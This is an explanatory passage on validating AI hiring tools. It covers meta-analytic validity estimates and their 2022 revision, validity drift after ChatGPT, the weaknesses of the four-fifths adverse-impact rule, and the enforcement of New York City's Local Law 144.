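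Take the 40 studies again. If the performance ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the corrected average is 0.26. The leftover standard deviation is √0.0056, or 0.075, which the same correction turns into 0.097. The usual summary is the 80 percent credibility interval, which runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the estimated true validities:

0.26 ± 1.28 × 0.097 = 0.13 to 0.38

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average validity. Here the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.20 to 0.31, and it would keep shrinking if researchers added studies. The credibility interval would not, because it describes real differences between settings. A new employer cares about its own setting, so the credibility interval is more relevant.

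An employer with a little data of its own can combine it with the borrowed evidence by weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. Suppose the phone company studies 70 agents and finds an uncorrected correlation of only 0.05. The borrowed estimate is 0.20 with a variance of 0.0056, and the local one is 0.05 with a variance of 0.0134. The combined estimate is

(0.20/0.0056 + 0.05/0.0134) / (1/0.0056 + 1/0.0134) ≈ 0.16

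The disappointing local result lowers the estimate from 0.20 to 0.16. The same result from 1,000 agents would lower it to about 0.07. The calculation assumes that the phone company's setting belongs to the same family as the 40 in the meta-analysis, which is reasonable for a typing test but much harder to justify for a model.

### Borrowing evidence without a meta-analysis

Transportability is the narrower claim that one study applies to one new job, and it depends on comparing analyses of the two jobs. Suppose agents on the insurance company's claims line spend 40 percent of their time collecting details of accidents, which billing agents never do, while billing agents spend 25 percent explaining charges, which claims agents never do. If both groups spend the rest of their time finding records, typing and calming people, the overlap might be about 60 percent of the working day. No formula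 sets how much overlap is enough. The analyst also has to check whether the applicants are alike, since a test that distinguishes between school-leavers may not distinguish between people who have all worked in call centres before.

Synthetic validity breaks the job into components, uses evidence about each component from any job that contains it, and combines that evidence to estimate validity for the whole job. A company with twelve customer-service agents could use a study of hospital clerks to learn how well a typing test predicts record-keeping, and a study of airline desk staff to learn how well a role-play predicts skill at calming angry customers.

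Say the typing test correlates 0.40 with record-keeping and 0.05 with calming customers, that the two parts of the job count equally, and that people's performance on them correlates 0.20. The test's validity for the whole job is then

(0.40 + 0.05) / √(2 + 2 × 0.20) ≈ 0.29

If the role-play correlates 0.05 with record-keeping and 0.35 with calming customers, its validity for the whole job is 0.26. If the two tests are uncorrelated, using both gives a validity of √(0.29² + 0.26²), or about 0.39. The weak point is the assumption that typing helps record-keeping as much on a billing line as in a hospital. The method also needs a separate score for each part of the job, so it can't be used on a model that returns only one overall number.

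### The 2022 revision

For more than twenty years, most people who borrowed validity evidence took it from a summary that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. They estimated the validity of both cognitive ability tests and structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions, at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021; printed in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 2022) that most of the summary's figures were too high.

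Their argument concerns the correction for range restriction, in particular *U*, the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among those hired. Few studies report *U*, so meta-analysts averaged it over the studies that did and applied that average to every study.

The studies that report *U* are mostly predictive, and in some of them the employer hired on the test being studied. If an employer hires the top half by test score, *U* is about 1.67. But about 80 percent of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent, so the people tested were already employees, chosen some other way, often by interview. If the employer hired the top half on an interview that correlates 0.30 with the test, *U* is only about 1.03. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.20 gives 0.32 if *U* is 1.67 and 0.21 if *U* is 1.03. Sackett and colleagues preferred not to correct where they had no sound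 basis for estimating *U*.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the follow-up for practitioners, lists the old and new estimates side by side. The upper ends of the intervals below follow from its averages and standard deviations.

| Procedure | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | 80% credibility interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
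| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

Newer data also moved some of the estimates, so not every change comes from the new approach to range restriction. The last row weakens the case for the many rubrics, human- and machine-written, that ask for a number of years.

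The intervals matter as much as the averages. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but a cautious employer might prefer empirically keyed biodata because the lower limit of its interval is 0.26, compared with 0.18 for structured interviews. Sackett and colleagues suggest that validity varies because a label such as "structured interview" covers many different procedures, some employers build their procedures more carefully than others, and studies often fail to document what "overall performance" meant. The label "AI interview" covers at least as wide a range of procedures.

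The estimated validity of cognitive ability tests fell further in a 2022 meta-analysis by Griebe and colleagues, which Sackett and colleagues report. It covered 113 studies from this century and found an average validity of 0.16 before corrections and 0.23 after. The data behind the old estimate of 0.51 were at least 50 years old and came mostly from manufacturing. Griebe and colleagues think ability now explains less of performance because more jobs depend on teamwork and on dealing with people. If so, the tests' validity did not generalize across time.

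### The critics' replies

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) responded in the same journal with conditions under which range restriction does matter in concurrent studies. Sackett and colleagues agreed that such conditions exist. But they calculated that the test would have to correlate above 0.70 with whatever the employer hired on, and that the employer would have to hire one applicant in ten or fewer. They find it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

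*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* examines the three propositions behind the revision: that restriction in a concurrent study is always indirect, that the test is rarely close to the original basis for hiring, and that indirect restriction therefore narrows test scores only slightly. Ones and Viswesvaran defend corrections in concurrent studies in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. Critics also point out that hiring narrows the range of performance as well as test scores.

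Making no correction for range restriction probably understates validity somewhat, even if the old uniform correction overstated it by more. Suppose an employer hires the top half of applicants on an interview that correlates 0.50 with a test and 0.40 with performance, and that the test's true validity is 0.30. The spread of test scores is only 8 percent smaller among the people hired than among applicants, so *U*, the ratio of the two spreads, is 1.09, which suggests little correction is needed. But the correlation between test and performance falls from 0.30 to 0.20, because the interview has already removed many of the people who would have scored low on both. Correcting with *U* = 1.09 raises it only to 0.22. If the interview correlates 0.30 with the test, a more typical figure, the correlation between test and performance falls to 0.24 instead.

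Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, trace the dispute to older ones over the same government test data and argue that a low validity estimate for cognitive ability leads to paradoxes. *The need for considered estimation versus conservative estimation* (2025) argues against ranking procedures when only some of the estimates have been corrected. Its simulations show that this creates bias and leads to wrong decisions, and it recommends careful corrections for every procedure and checks on how much the assumptions matter.

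The dispute is still open in 2026. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Hayes, Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, published a further joint article in September 2025. Both sides accept the correction formulas but disagree about the values to put into them. For the recent studies of cognitive ability, raising the observed 0.16 to the old figure of 0.51 would require a reliability of 0.60 and a *U* of about 2.8, which is roughly what would result if every employer had hired strictly by test score and taken only the top 4 percent of applicants. The old figure is therefore very unlikely to be right for current jobs, whichever side is right about the older data.

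This matters to an auditor when a vendor reports that a model does "as well as" an established test, because the comparison figure may be 0.51 or 0.23, depending on which summary the vendor read. The uncorrected coefficients are the fairer comparison.

### What would generalize, if the test is a model?

None of the meta-analyses in the revision cover machine-learning models. Sackett and colleagues say that readers asked for a comparison with video interviews, games and machine-scored essays, but that there is not yet a body of evidence to support one. An employer that wants to use evidence from another setting to support a model has to decide whether that evidence is about the quality the model measures, one fitted algorithm, or a vendor's product.

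SIOP's 2023 recommendations on AI-based assessments give three reasons to doubt that validity generalizes for these tools in the usual way. The score may not correspond to any identifiable characteristic, the algorithm may be too opaque to examine, and the developer may update it regularly.

The traditional kind of evidence is about a **quality**. Hundreds of studies of structured interviews support the validity of a new one because experts can recognise what the interviews have in common. That evidence could also apply to a model that measured the same thing. If a model's scores correlate 0.66 with structured interview ratings whose validity is 0.42, the model's validity would be about 0.28, provided it differed from the interviewers only by random noise. As with agreement with recruiters, though, the two correlations alone allow any validity from −0.40 to 0.96. Even this limited evidence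 doesn't apply to a model with no identifiable characteristic.

Evidence about a **fitted algorithm** works more like evidence about a fixed questionnaire. If the insurance company's model has frozen weights, its study can support the phone company's use of the same weights, provided the jobs and applicants are similar. But a model can use features whose meaning depends on the place. Time since the last job might indicate reliability in a city with plenty of work and nothing in a town where the main employer has just closed. An expert who can't read the weights to check for such features has no way to argue that the two settings are alike in the respects that matter. Zhao and Wei also note that translating an English benchmark into Chinese does not reproduce local credentials, data conventions or legal duties.

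A general-purpose language model adds a further difficulty because its weights stay the same but its effective criteria change with the job, as they did between developers and content writers on Malt. A validity coefficient for the developer ratings would therefore apply to a different scoring key from the one the model uses for writers.

Vendors usually offer evidence about a **product**, which is the hardest kind to interpret. If a vendor fits a new model for each client, "an average validity of 0.20 across 40 clients" describes forty different models. That average is some evidence about the vendor's way of working, but if the true validities have a standard deviation of 0.10, one client in ten has a model with a validity below about 0.07. Clients who supplied outcome data are also likely to be large firms with well-kept records, so the next client may do worse than the average. A buyer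 should ask for the spread of validities and the number of clients left out of the average.

### A new version is a new test

A test publisher who rewrites a quarter of the questions has to show that the new form works like the old one. Switching the model version or editing the prompt takes seconds and can alter a hiring model at least as much. Interview ratings changed with the model in a study by Zhu and colleagues, and résumé choices changed with the wording of the prompt in a study by Castleman and colleagues.

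A validation study on the billing line would take almost five years, which makes this worse. If the vendor updates the model every three months, the version studied will be nearly twenty updates out of date when the results arrive.

A bridging study partly answers this question. The company keeps the applications it has already scored, runs the new version on them, and correlates the two sets of scores. The correlation must be very high to guarantee much about the new version's validity. If the old version's validity was 0.30 and the two versions correlate 0.98, the new version's validity could in principle be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.48. Guaranteeing that it is at least 0.20 requires a correlation of about 0.995. These are worst cases, and a version that correlates 0.98 with its predecessor will usually predict about as well. If the correlation is only 0.80 or 0.90, the old evidence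 is a weak basis for using the new version.

If the company has outcome records for those past applicants, it can do better by correlating the new scores directly with performance. It should also compare pass rates, since a new version can keep the old ranking and still pass more applicants at a fixed cutoff. It should rerun the comparison after any edit to the prompt, even one that seems trivial.

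None of this works unless the company knows that something changed. It can ask for a contract that requires the vendor to fix the version, announce updates in advance, and keep the old version running long enough to compare it with the new one.

### When the applicants change and the model doesn't

Even if the model is frozen, the people it scores will change. The best evidence of how much damage this can do comes from freelance work.

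Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Their data cover about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, score the proposals on nine questions. Five, which counted double, were about how well the proposal fitted the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details. The other four were about general matters such as relevant experience and clear English. Proposals that nearly copied another by the same worker got no credit for fit.

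This is close to what an employer does when it has a language model score cover letters against a rubric, and at first the score was useful. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation stronger improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $25.67 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had some reason to value strong proposals. Among workers who got the job, each extra point on the 18-point scale was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing with a five-star rating. The correlation was real but small, about 0.11, and Galdin and Silbert argue that it arose because strong proposals took effort. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote a better one and also did better work.

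By the spring of 2024, the estimated relationship between proposal scores and five-star completion had fallen to almost exactly zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.5 to +0.5 percentage points per point of score. The later sample is smaller, with 1,659 hires against 8,185, but the difference between the two periods is far too large to be due to chance. Hiring had also partly adapted, but a stronger proposal was still worth $14.85.

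Galdin and Silbert scored proposals from both periods with the same model and rubric. The platform had introduced a tool that writes proposals with one click. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, against 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and among them, workers who spent more time got lower scores. Time spent still predicted a five-star finish almost as well as before, but the scores no longer reflected it.

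The standard deviation of scores rose from 3.0 to 4.6 after ChatGPT. This might have reassured an auditor watching only the scores, because the rubric seemed to separate applicants better than before. The only warning in the scores was that the average had also risen.

The outcome data cover only people who were hired, and a five-star rating is one client's opinion of a small job. Employers also posted longer descriptions in the later period, and the mix of tasks may have shifted. Narrower selection is an unlikely explanation for the drop, though, because employers were relying on proposals less. The study's most quoted figures come from simulating a market where writing carries no information, using a model fitted to the earlier data, rather than from counting who got hired after ChatGPT. In that simulation, Galdin and Silbert report that the most able fifth of workers are hired 19 percent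 less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

### Test scores after ChatGPT

Formal tests seem to have held up better, at least on average. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool compared applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test before and after ChatGPT's release. The changes were statistically significant but close to zero and inconsistent in direction. They also examined whether age made a difference, since younger people use chatbots more.

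A stable average score limits how much cheating can have lowered a test's validity. If 5 percent of applicants cheated and each gained one standard deviation, the average would rise by 0.05 standard deviations, and a validity of 0.30 would fall only to about 0.29. But if the cutoff were set so that one in ten honest applicants passed, cheaters would make up about 17 percent of those who passed. An employer can therefore learn little from average scores about who is above the cutoff.

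The difference between the two studies probably comes from the material. A chatbot can write a tailored proposal in seconds, and nobody is watching. Many cognitive tests have a time limit, so copying questions back and forth uses up time the candidate needs, though that advantage will shrink as assistants get better at reading the screen and answering directly. AI help can also make a score more valid. If the job doesn't require polished English, a tool that evens out the English in applications removes an irrelevant difference between candidates.

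Applicants may also behave differently because the employer has started using a model. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse, 2026) reports research with more than 13,000 participants, in which people who believed an algorithm was judging them stressed their analytical strengths and played down empathy and creativity. On the billing line, that would hide some of what the company most needs to see. A vendor that validated its model on interviews conducted by people might find that candidates talk differently once they know about the model. The research shows that behaviour changes, but how much this lowers validity is still unknown.

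Detecting this kind of drift from job outcomes is slow. To detect a fall in validity from 0.20 to zero between two groups of hires, with the usual 80 percent power, the company needs about 385 people in each group. For a faster check, the phone company could invite 100 applicants a year, chosen without regard to their scores, to handle one simulated call themselves under supervision, and correlate the results with the model's scores for their written applications. If that correlation was 0.40 when the company adopted the model and is 0.05 two years later, the company has good reason to stop using the written applications without waiting for anybody to fail at the job.

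## Why do adverse-impact ratio rules mislead?

Many vendors and auditors first compare how often a model selects people from different groups, and some check nothing else. This comparison takes an afternoon and needs no data on job outcomes, whereas correlating a model's scores with those outcomes can take years. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often.

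### The rule and its exceptions

EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which federal agencies wrote in 1979 to explain the Uniform Guidelines, gives an example in which an employer hires 60 percent of white applicants, 51 percent of Black applicants, 48 percent of Hispanic applicants and 45 percent of American Indian applicants. The ratios of the last three rates to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 indicates adverse impact, so only the American Indian ratio does.

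Thomas (2009), in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, traces the 0.80 figure to a panel of 32 professionals that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971. California published it in guidelines the next year, and four federal agencies adopted it in 1978. The introduction to *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (EEOC, 1978) describes it as a rule of thumb for directing enforcement at serious discrepancies, not a legal definition of discrimination.

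EEOC's text of the Guidelines also lists exceptions to the rule. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. Suppose the phone company advertises jobs on its billing line heavily to women and attracts many who have never done similar work. Its ratio for women may drop below 0.80 even though it judges every application as before.

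Courts have mostly declined to treat a ratio of 0.80 as decisive. As Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes a group. Statistics are only the first step in such a case. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related, and the person suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. The Guidelines' legal standing is now in dispute, but the ratio is already used well beyond them.

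### One test, several verdicts

Suppose men score half a standard deviation higher than women on average on a test, both sets of scores are normally distributed, and the company can place its cutoff anywhere. For each cutoff, the last column of the table shows the largest gap between the groups, in standard deviations, that would still give a ratio of 0.80.

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio | Largest gap that satisfies the rule |
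| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 70% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 63% | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.37 | 0.12 |

The test is the same in every row, but an employer that uses it to screen out the lowest-scoring 15 percent of men satisfies the rule, while one that keeps only the top 10 percent fails badly. Models often pick a few people out of thousands, and at such low selection rates even a gap of an eighth of a standard deviation between the groups' average scores breaks the rule.

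A hiring process that fails an adverse-impact ratio rule may do less harm than one that passes. Raghavan and Kim compare a process that hires 2 percent of white and 1.5 percent of Black applicants with one that hires 90 and 73 percent. Under the four-fifths rule, the first fails with a ratio of 0.75 and the second passes with 0.81. But compared with hiring at the white rate, the first process hires 5 fewer of every thousand Black applicants, while the second hires 170 fewer.

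### Too few people, or too many

If a company selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the adverse-impact ratio is 0.70. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.80, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If sex made no difference to who was selected, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 52 percent of the time.

An unbiased process can often break the four-fifths rule by chance. Suppose every applicant has the same 50 percent chance of selection. With 20 men and 20 women, the ratio of their selection rates will fall below 0.80 for one sex or the other about 46 percent of the time. With 200 of each, that happens about 3 percent of the time. But if every applicant has only a 10 percent chance, it happens about 45 percent of the time even with 200 of each, because the number of people selected matters much more than the number who apply.

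In *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) simulated two-stage hiring in which both groups came from identical populations. Any violation of the rule was therefore a false alarm, and false alarms were common.

The agencies anticipated that small numbers could make the ratio misleading. In one of their examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black selection rate would have been higher, at 20 percent against 18.75. The agencies said they would generally not act on a gap that a single different choice could reverse, unless the pattern continued over time. An auditor can check for this in a few seconds, and a surprising number of reported violations at small firms would depend on a single hire.

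Large samples cause the opposite error. Suppose a model passes 50 percent of 10,000 men and 47 percent of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.94, well above the 0.80 threshold. But the difference is more than 4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 45,000 times. At the men's rate, 300 more women would have passed. The Guidelines cover this case with an exception for significant differences, but anyone who checks only whether the ratio exceeds 0.80 will miss it.

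### Rejections and pooled counts

The rule compares groups' pass rates, but comparing their failure rates can lead to the opposite conclusion. In the agencies' example, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10 percent of Hispanic people and 4 percent of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, so the ratio is 0.94, but Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies would count this as adverse impact despite the ratio. In a more extreme case, a model that screens out 1 percent of men and 20 percent of women would satisfy the rule with a ratio of 0.81.

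Combining jobs can hide a gap or even turn it round. Suppose the phone company hires for its billing line and for a more competitive sales desk:

| | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio below 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing line | 60 of 100 (60%) | 168 of 400 (42%) | 0.70, for women |
| Sales desk | 80 of 400 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70, for women |
| Both together | 140 of 500 (28%) | 182 of 500 (36%) | 0.77, for men |

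When women are selected at a lower rate than men in each job, but most women apply for the job that is easier to get, the combined figures can suggest adverse impact against men. The Guidelines call for a separate calculation for each job, which prevents this error. A vendor that reports one ratio across all its clients is exposed to it.

A hiring process can satisfy the rule at every stage and still violate it overall. If a model, a test and an interview each select women at 0.90 times the men's rate, women's overall ratio is 0.73. An acceptable overall ratio can also hide a stage that violates the rule. Suppose a model passes 100 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, and managers then hire 20 of each. The overall ratio is 1.00, but the model's own ratio is 0.60, and 40 more women would have reached the managers if the model had passed women at the men's rate.

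Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" policy, the agencies would usually leave this second process alone. Employee representatives objected in 1978 that equal opportunity is an individual right, so hiring some women does not excuse unfairly rejecting others. The agencies answered that they were only deciding where to focus their enforcement, and that a rejected applicant could still bring a case. The policy is reasonable for that purpose but poorly suited to auditing a model, because the audit is about that one component of the hiring process.

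Adverse-impact ratios can hide a gap even within a single job and a single stage, because the agencies saw no need to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the model passes 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 32 Black women. The ratio is 0.82 for women against men and for Black applicants against white applicants, but 0.64 for Black women against everyone else.

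### Do significance tests solve the problem?

Some employers and psychologists asked the agencies in 1978 to rely mainly on a test of statistical significance, which would dismiss the difference between 10 and 7 out of 20 but detect the difference between 50 and 47 percent. Courts often consider statistical significance.

The agencies reasonably refused to rely mainly on significance tests because most employers don't hire enough people for any one job. If a company's true selection rates are 50 percent for men and 25 percent for women, a test at the 5 percent level with 20 applicants of each sex would miss the difference nearly two times in three. Raghavan and Kim's own example of a meaningful gap, 30 of 100 men against 20 of 100 women, isn't significant at that level either.

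Different tests can also disagree. If the company selects 13 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.03 and Fisher's exact test gives 0.06. Each side in a lawsuit could choose the test that favors its case.

With enough data, nearly any gap becomes statistically significant, just as nearly any validity coefficient does. If a job platform screens a million men and a million women and passes 50.0 and 49.8 percent, the gap is almost 3 standard errors, although the ratio of the pass rates is 0.996. A significant result may therefore reflect the employer's size more than its conduct. The sample needed to detect a gap also depends on the selection rate. Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes roughly 1,560 people per group when the rates are 50 and 55 percent, but only about 155 when they are 0.1 and 5.1 percent.

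Courts deal with this by considering both the size of the gap and its statistical significance. An auditor can show both by reporting a confidence interval for the ratio. For selection rates of 10 out of 20 and 7 out of 20, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.33 to 1.47, so the data are compatible with severe adverse impact against women and with a clear advantage for them. For the two groups of 10,000, it runs from 0.91 to 0.97, which leaves little doubt that the gap is real and fairly small.

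### A lottery has no adverse impact

The main weakness of the adverse-impact ratio is that it leaves out job performance, and better statistics don't fix that. Selection rates depend only on who passed and which group they belong to, so the ratio doesn't show whether the selection criteria make sense.

Suppose the phone company fills its 40 billing jobs by drawing names from a hat. Over many rounds the ratio will settle near 1.00, although a single round with 80 men and 80 women will break the four-fifths rule about one time in three. As in the earlier example of a worthless test, about 20 of the 40 hires will work out. Raghavan and Kim point out more generally that a model with purely random predictions has no validity and no disparity.

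The Guidelines require evidence of validity only for procedures with adverse impact. Before the final version appeared, psychologists objected that this seemed to encourage employers to use invalid procedures as long as groups were selected at similar rates. The agencies kept the limit but added that procedures should be as job-related as possible. This was legally defensible because the law they were enforcing concerned discrimination, not bad hiring. But a vendor's claim that its model satisfies the four-fifths rule doesn't show that the model can pick good employees.

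The ratio can also be balanced when a model's scores predict job performance better for one group than for another. Suppose the scores have a validity of 0.4 for men and zero for women, both groups have the same score distribution, and the company hires the top quarter of each group. The adverse-impact ratio is 1.00. If half of the applicants in each group would succeed in the job, about 71 percent of the men hired will succeed, compared with only 50 percent of the women hired. The company will reject some capable women while hiring less capable ones, and managers may conclude from the performance of those hired that women are worse at the job.

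Raghavan and Kim point out that the ratio does have one advantage over validity evidence. A biased criterion can't distort it, because the calculation doesn't use the criterion. A model that has copied supervisors' bias against women can pass a test of differential prediction, but it will select fewer women, and the ratio will show that. Ratios and validity studies are therefore useful for finding different faults.

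### From rule of thumb to software setting

Computer scientists have made the rule stricter than its drafters intended. Under a widely used definition, a dataset "has disparate impact" if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is no more than 0.80 of the majority's. Popular software for measuring fairness includes the same definition. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that this equates one enforcement shortcut with a whole body of law.

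The Guidelines compare every group with whichever group has the highest selection rate, while the software definition compares a minority with the majority. If an employer selects 30 percent of the majority and 50 percent of a minority, the Guidelines' ratio is 0.60, which indicates adverse impact against the majority. The software ratio is 1.67, which does not count as disparate impact. The two definitions also treat a ratio of exactly 0.80 differently. In the agencies' example, the selection rate for Hispanic applicants is 48 percent, compared with 60 percent for the highest group, which is not adverse impact under the Guidelines but is "disparate impact" under the software definition.

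Watkins and colleagues stress that a court has to decide whom to compare (everyone in New York City, say, or only people living in Brooklyn), which statistical test suits the facts, and whether the employer has a good enough reason for the practice. Someone who applies a ratio formula to whatever dataset is at hand settles the first two questions, usually without noticing, and skips the third.

Calling the adverse-impact ratio irrelevant to a legal finding goes somewhat too far. Courts have sometimes accepted a ratio below 0.80 as enough to open a case, and some use it to judge whether a statistically significant gap is large enough to matter. The main objection still holds, because a ratio can be useful for deciding which employers to investigate without being a good definition of what they did wrong.

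### Can a developer optimise for both?

Developers ordinarily train a model to predict the label as accurately as possible, but they can also require that the impact ratio stay above 0.80. Some methods do this by giving the model each applicant's group, which many developers avoid because they fear that this is itself illegal discrimination. Other methods use the group only during training, not when scoring applicants. In practice, according to Raghavan and Kim, developers often build a model, test its selection rates, remove the features that contribute most to any gap, and repeat until the model passes.

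Whether this reduces accuracy depends on what else the developer can measure. Suppose the simulated billing call and a vocabulary test each have a validity of 0.30, but the gap between two groups is 0.1 standard deviations on the call and 0.8 on the vocabulary test. Within each group the two scores are unrelated, and the company passes the top quarter of the higher-scoring group.

| Model | Validity | Impact ratio |
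| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated call alone | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Call and vocabulary, equal weights | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Call and vocabulary, held to a ratio of 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Call and structured interview, equal weights | 0.42 | 0.83 |

With only the first two measures, the constraint cuts the weight on vocabulary to about a twelfth of the weight on the call, and most of the gain in validity disappears. The last row adds a structured interview with the same validity as the vocabulary test and a gap of only 0.1, also unrelated to the call. With the interview, the company can satisfy the rule without losing validity. The disagreement about whether fairness and validity conflict is largely about how often a measure like that interview exists.

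There is some evidence that developers who look for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups can often find one. Raghavan and Kim cite research showing that many different models can predict about equally well while producing very different gaps. One commercial hiring platform builds many versions of a model for each job and looks for one that is both accurate and balanced. Across 60 jobs at 26 employers, its average impact ratios with real candidates were 0.93 for Black applicants against white, 0.97 for Hispanic applicants against white and 0.98 for women against men. Individual jobs could still have ratios below 0.80. A test that predicts nothing can also produce high ratios just as easily, so the claim that the platform's models are both accurate and balanced depends on its validity evidence.

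Once a developer builds a model to reach 0.80, a reported ratio of 0.81 mostly confirms that the constraint worked. There are also ways to raise the number without improving anything:

- **Move the cutoff.** Passing 85 percent of men instead of 80 lifts the ratio in the earlier example from 0.79 to 0.83. If recruiters then call people from the top of the ranking and stop after the best tenth of the men, women's ratio among those called is still about 0.37.
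- **Change the test data.** If a model passes 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, adding 20 strong female candidates, of whom 16 pass, brings the women's rate to 30 percent and the ratio to 1.00. The model hasn't changed.
- **Choose the pool.** When software searches a database for the ten best matches, nobody has applied. The developer can compare those ten with everyone in the database, with people in the same industry or only with qualified people, and report whichever looks best.

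A developer may change a model's adverse-impact ratio by adding candidates to the data, sincerely believing that they make it more representative. The same model can also have a good ratio in New York and a bad one in Atlanta because different people apply, so a certificate that a model "passes" means little without the data used to calculate the ratio. Raghavan and Kim want developers to test for differential prediction and compare the model's validity between groups before release, when they have outcomes for everyone in the training data. Regulators lack this information after the fact.

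### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has tried to base regulation on the ratio. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit with impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), fines start at $500 for a first violation.

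For a tool that sorts people into pass and fail, the auditor compares selection rates as usual. Many tools give a score instead. For these, the city's rules require the auditor to find the median score of everybody in the data, calculate the share of each group that scored above it, and divide each share by the highest share. If two groups are the same size and their average scores differ by half a standard deviation, 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.67. If the employer sets an interview cutoff that only the top tenth of the higher-scoring group passes, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.37.

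Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that bias can't be reliably detected by comparing the shares of each group that score above the median, or by comparing average scores, as an earlier draft of the rule did. Both methods ignore differences elsewhere in the range. Suppose men's and women's scores are normally distributed with the same average, but women's standard deviation is a fifth smaller. Half of each group will score above the median, so the published ratio will be 1.00. But at a cutoff that a tenth of men pass, women's pass rate would be only about 0.55 times men's. A model that tends to give one group scores close to the average could easily produce this pattern.

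The law also leaves the auditor a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law doesn't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it. As the three-stage example showed, that choice alone can move a ratio from 0.90 to 0.73. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to carry out these audits, and their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) also lists data requirements and data reliability among the problems they met.

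Few of the city's many employers seem to have published audits at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites Groves and colleagues, who found only nineteen audits in the law's first six months. The count doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many used such tools. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, so an employer that regards its model as one input among several may conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

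The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that most of the reviewers' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department, and that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The reviewers also rechecked 32 companies where the city had found very little wrong, and found 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the publication of results.

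The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a way to find violations without a complaint or to investigate why so few people complain. Enforcement may still tighten. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), expects the department to become more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

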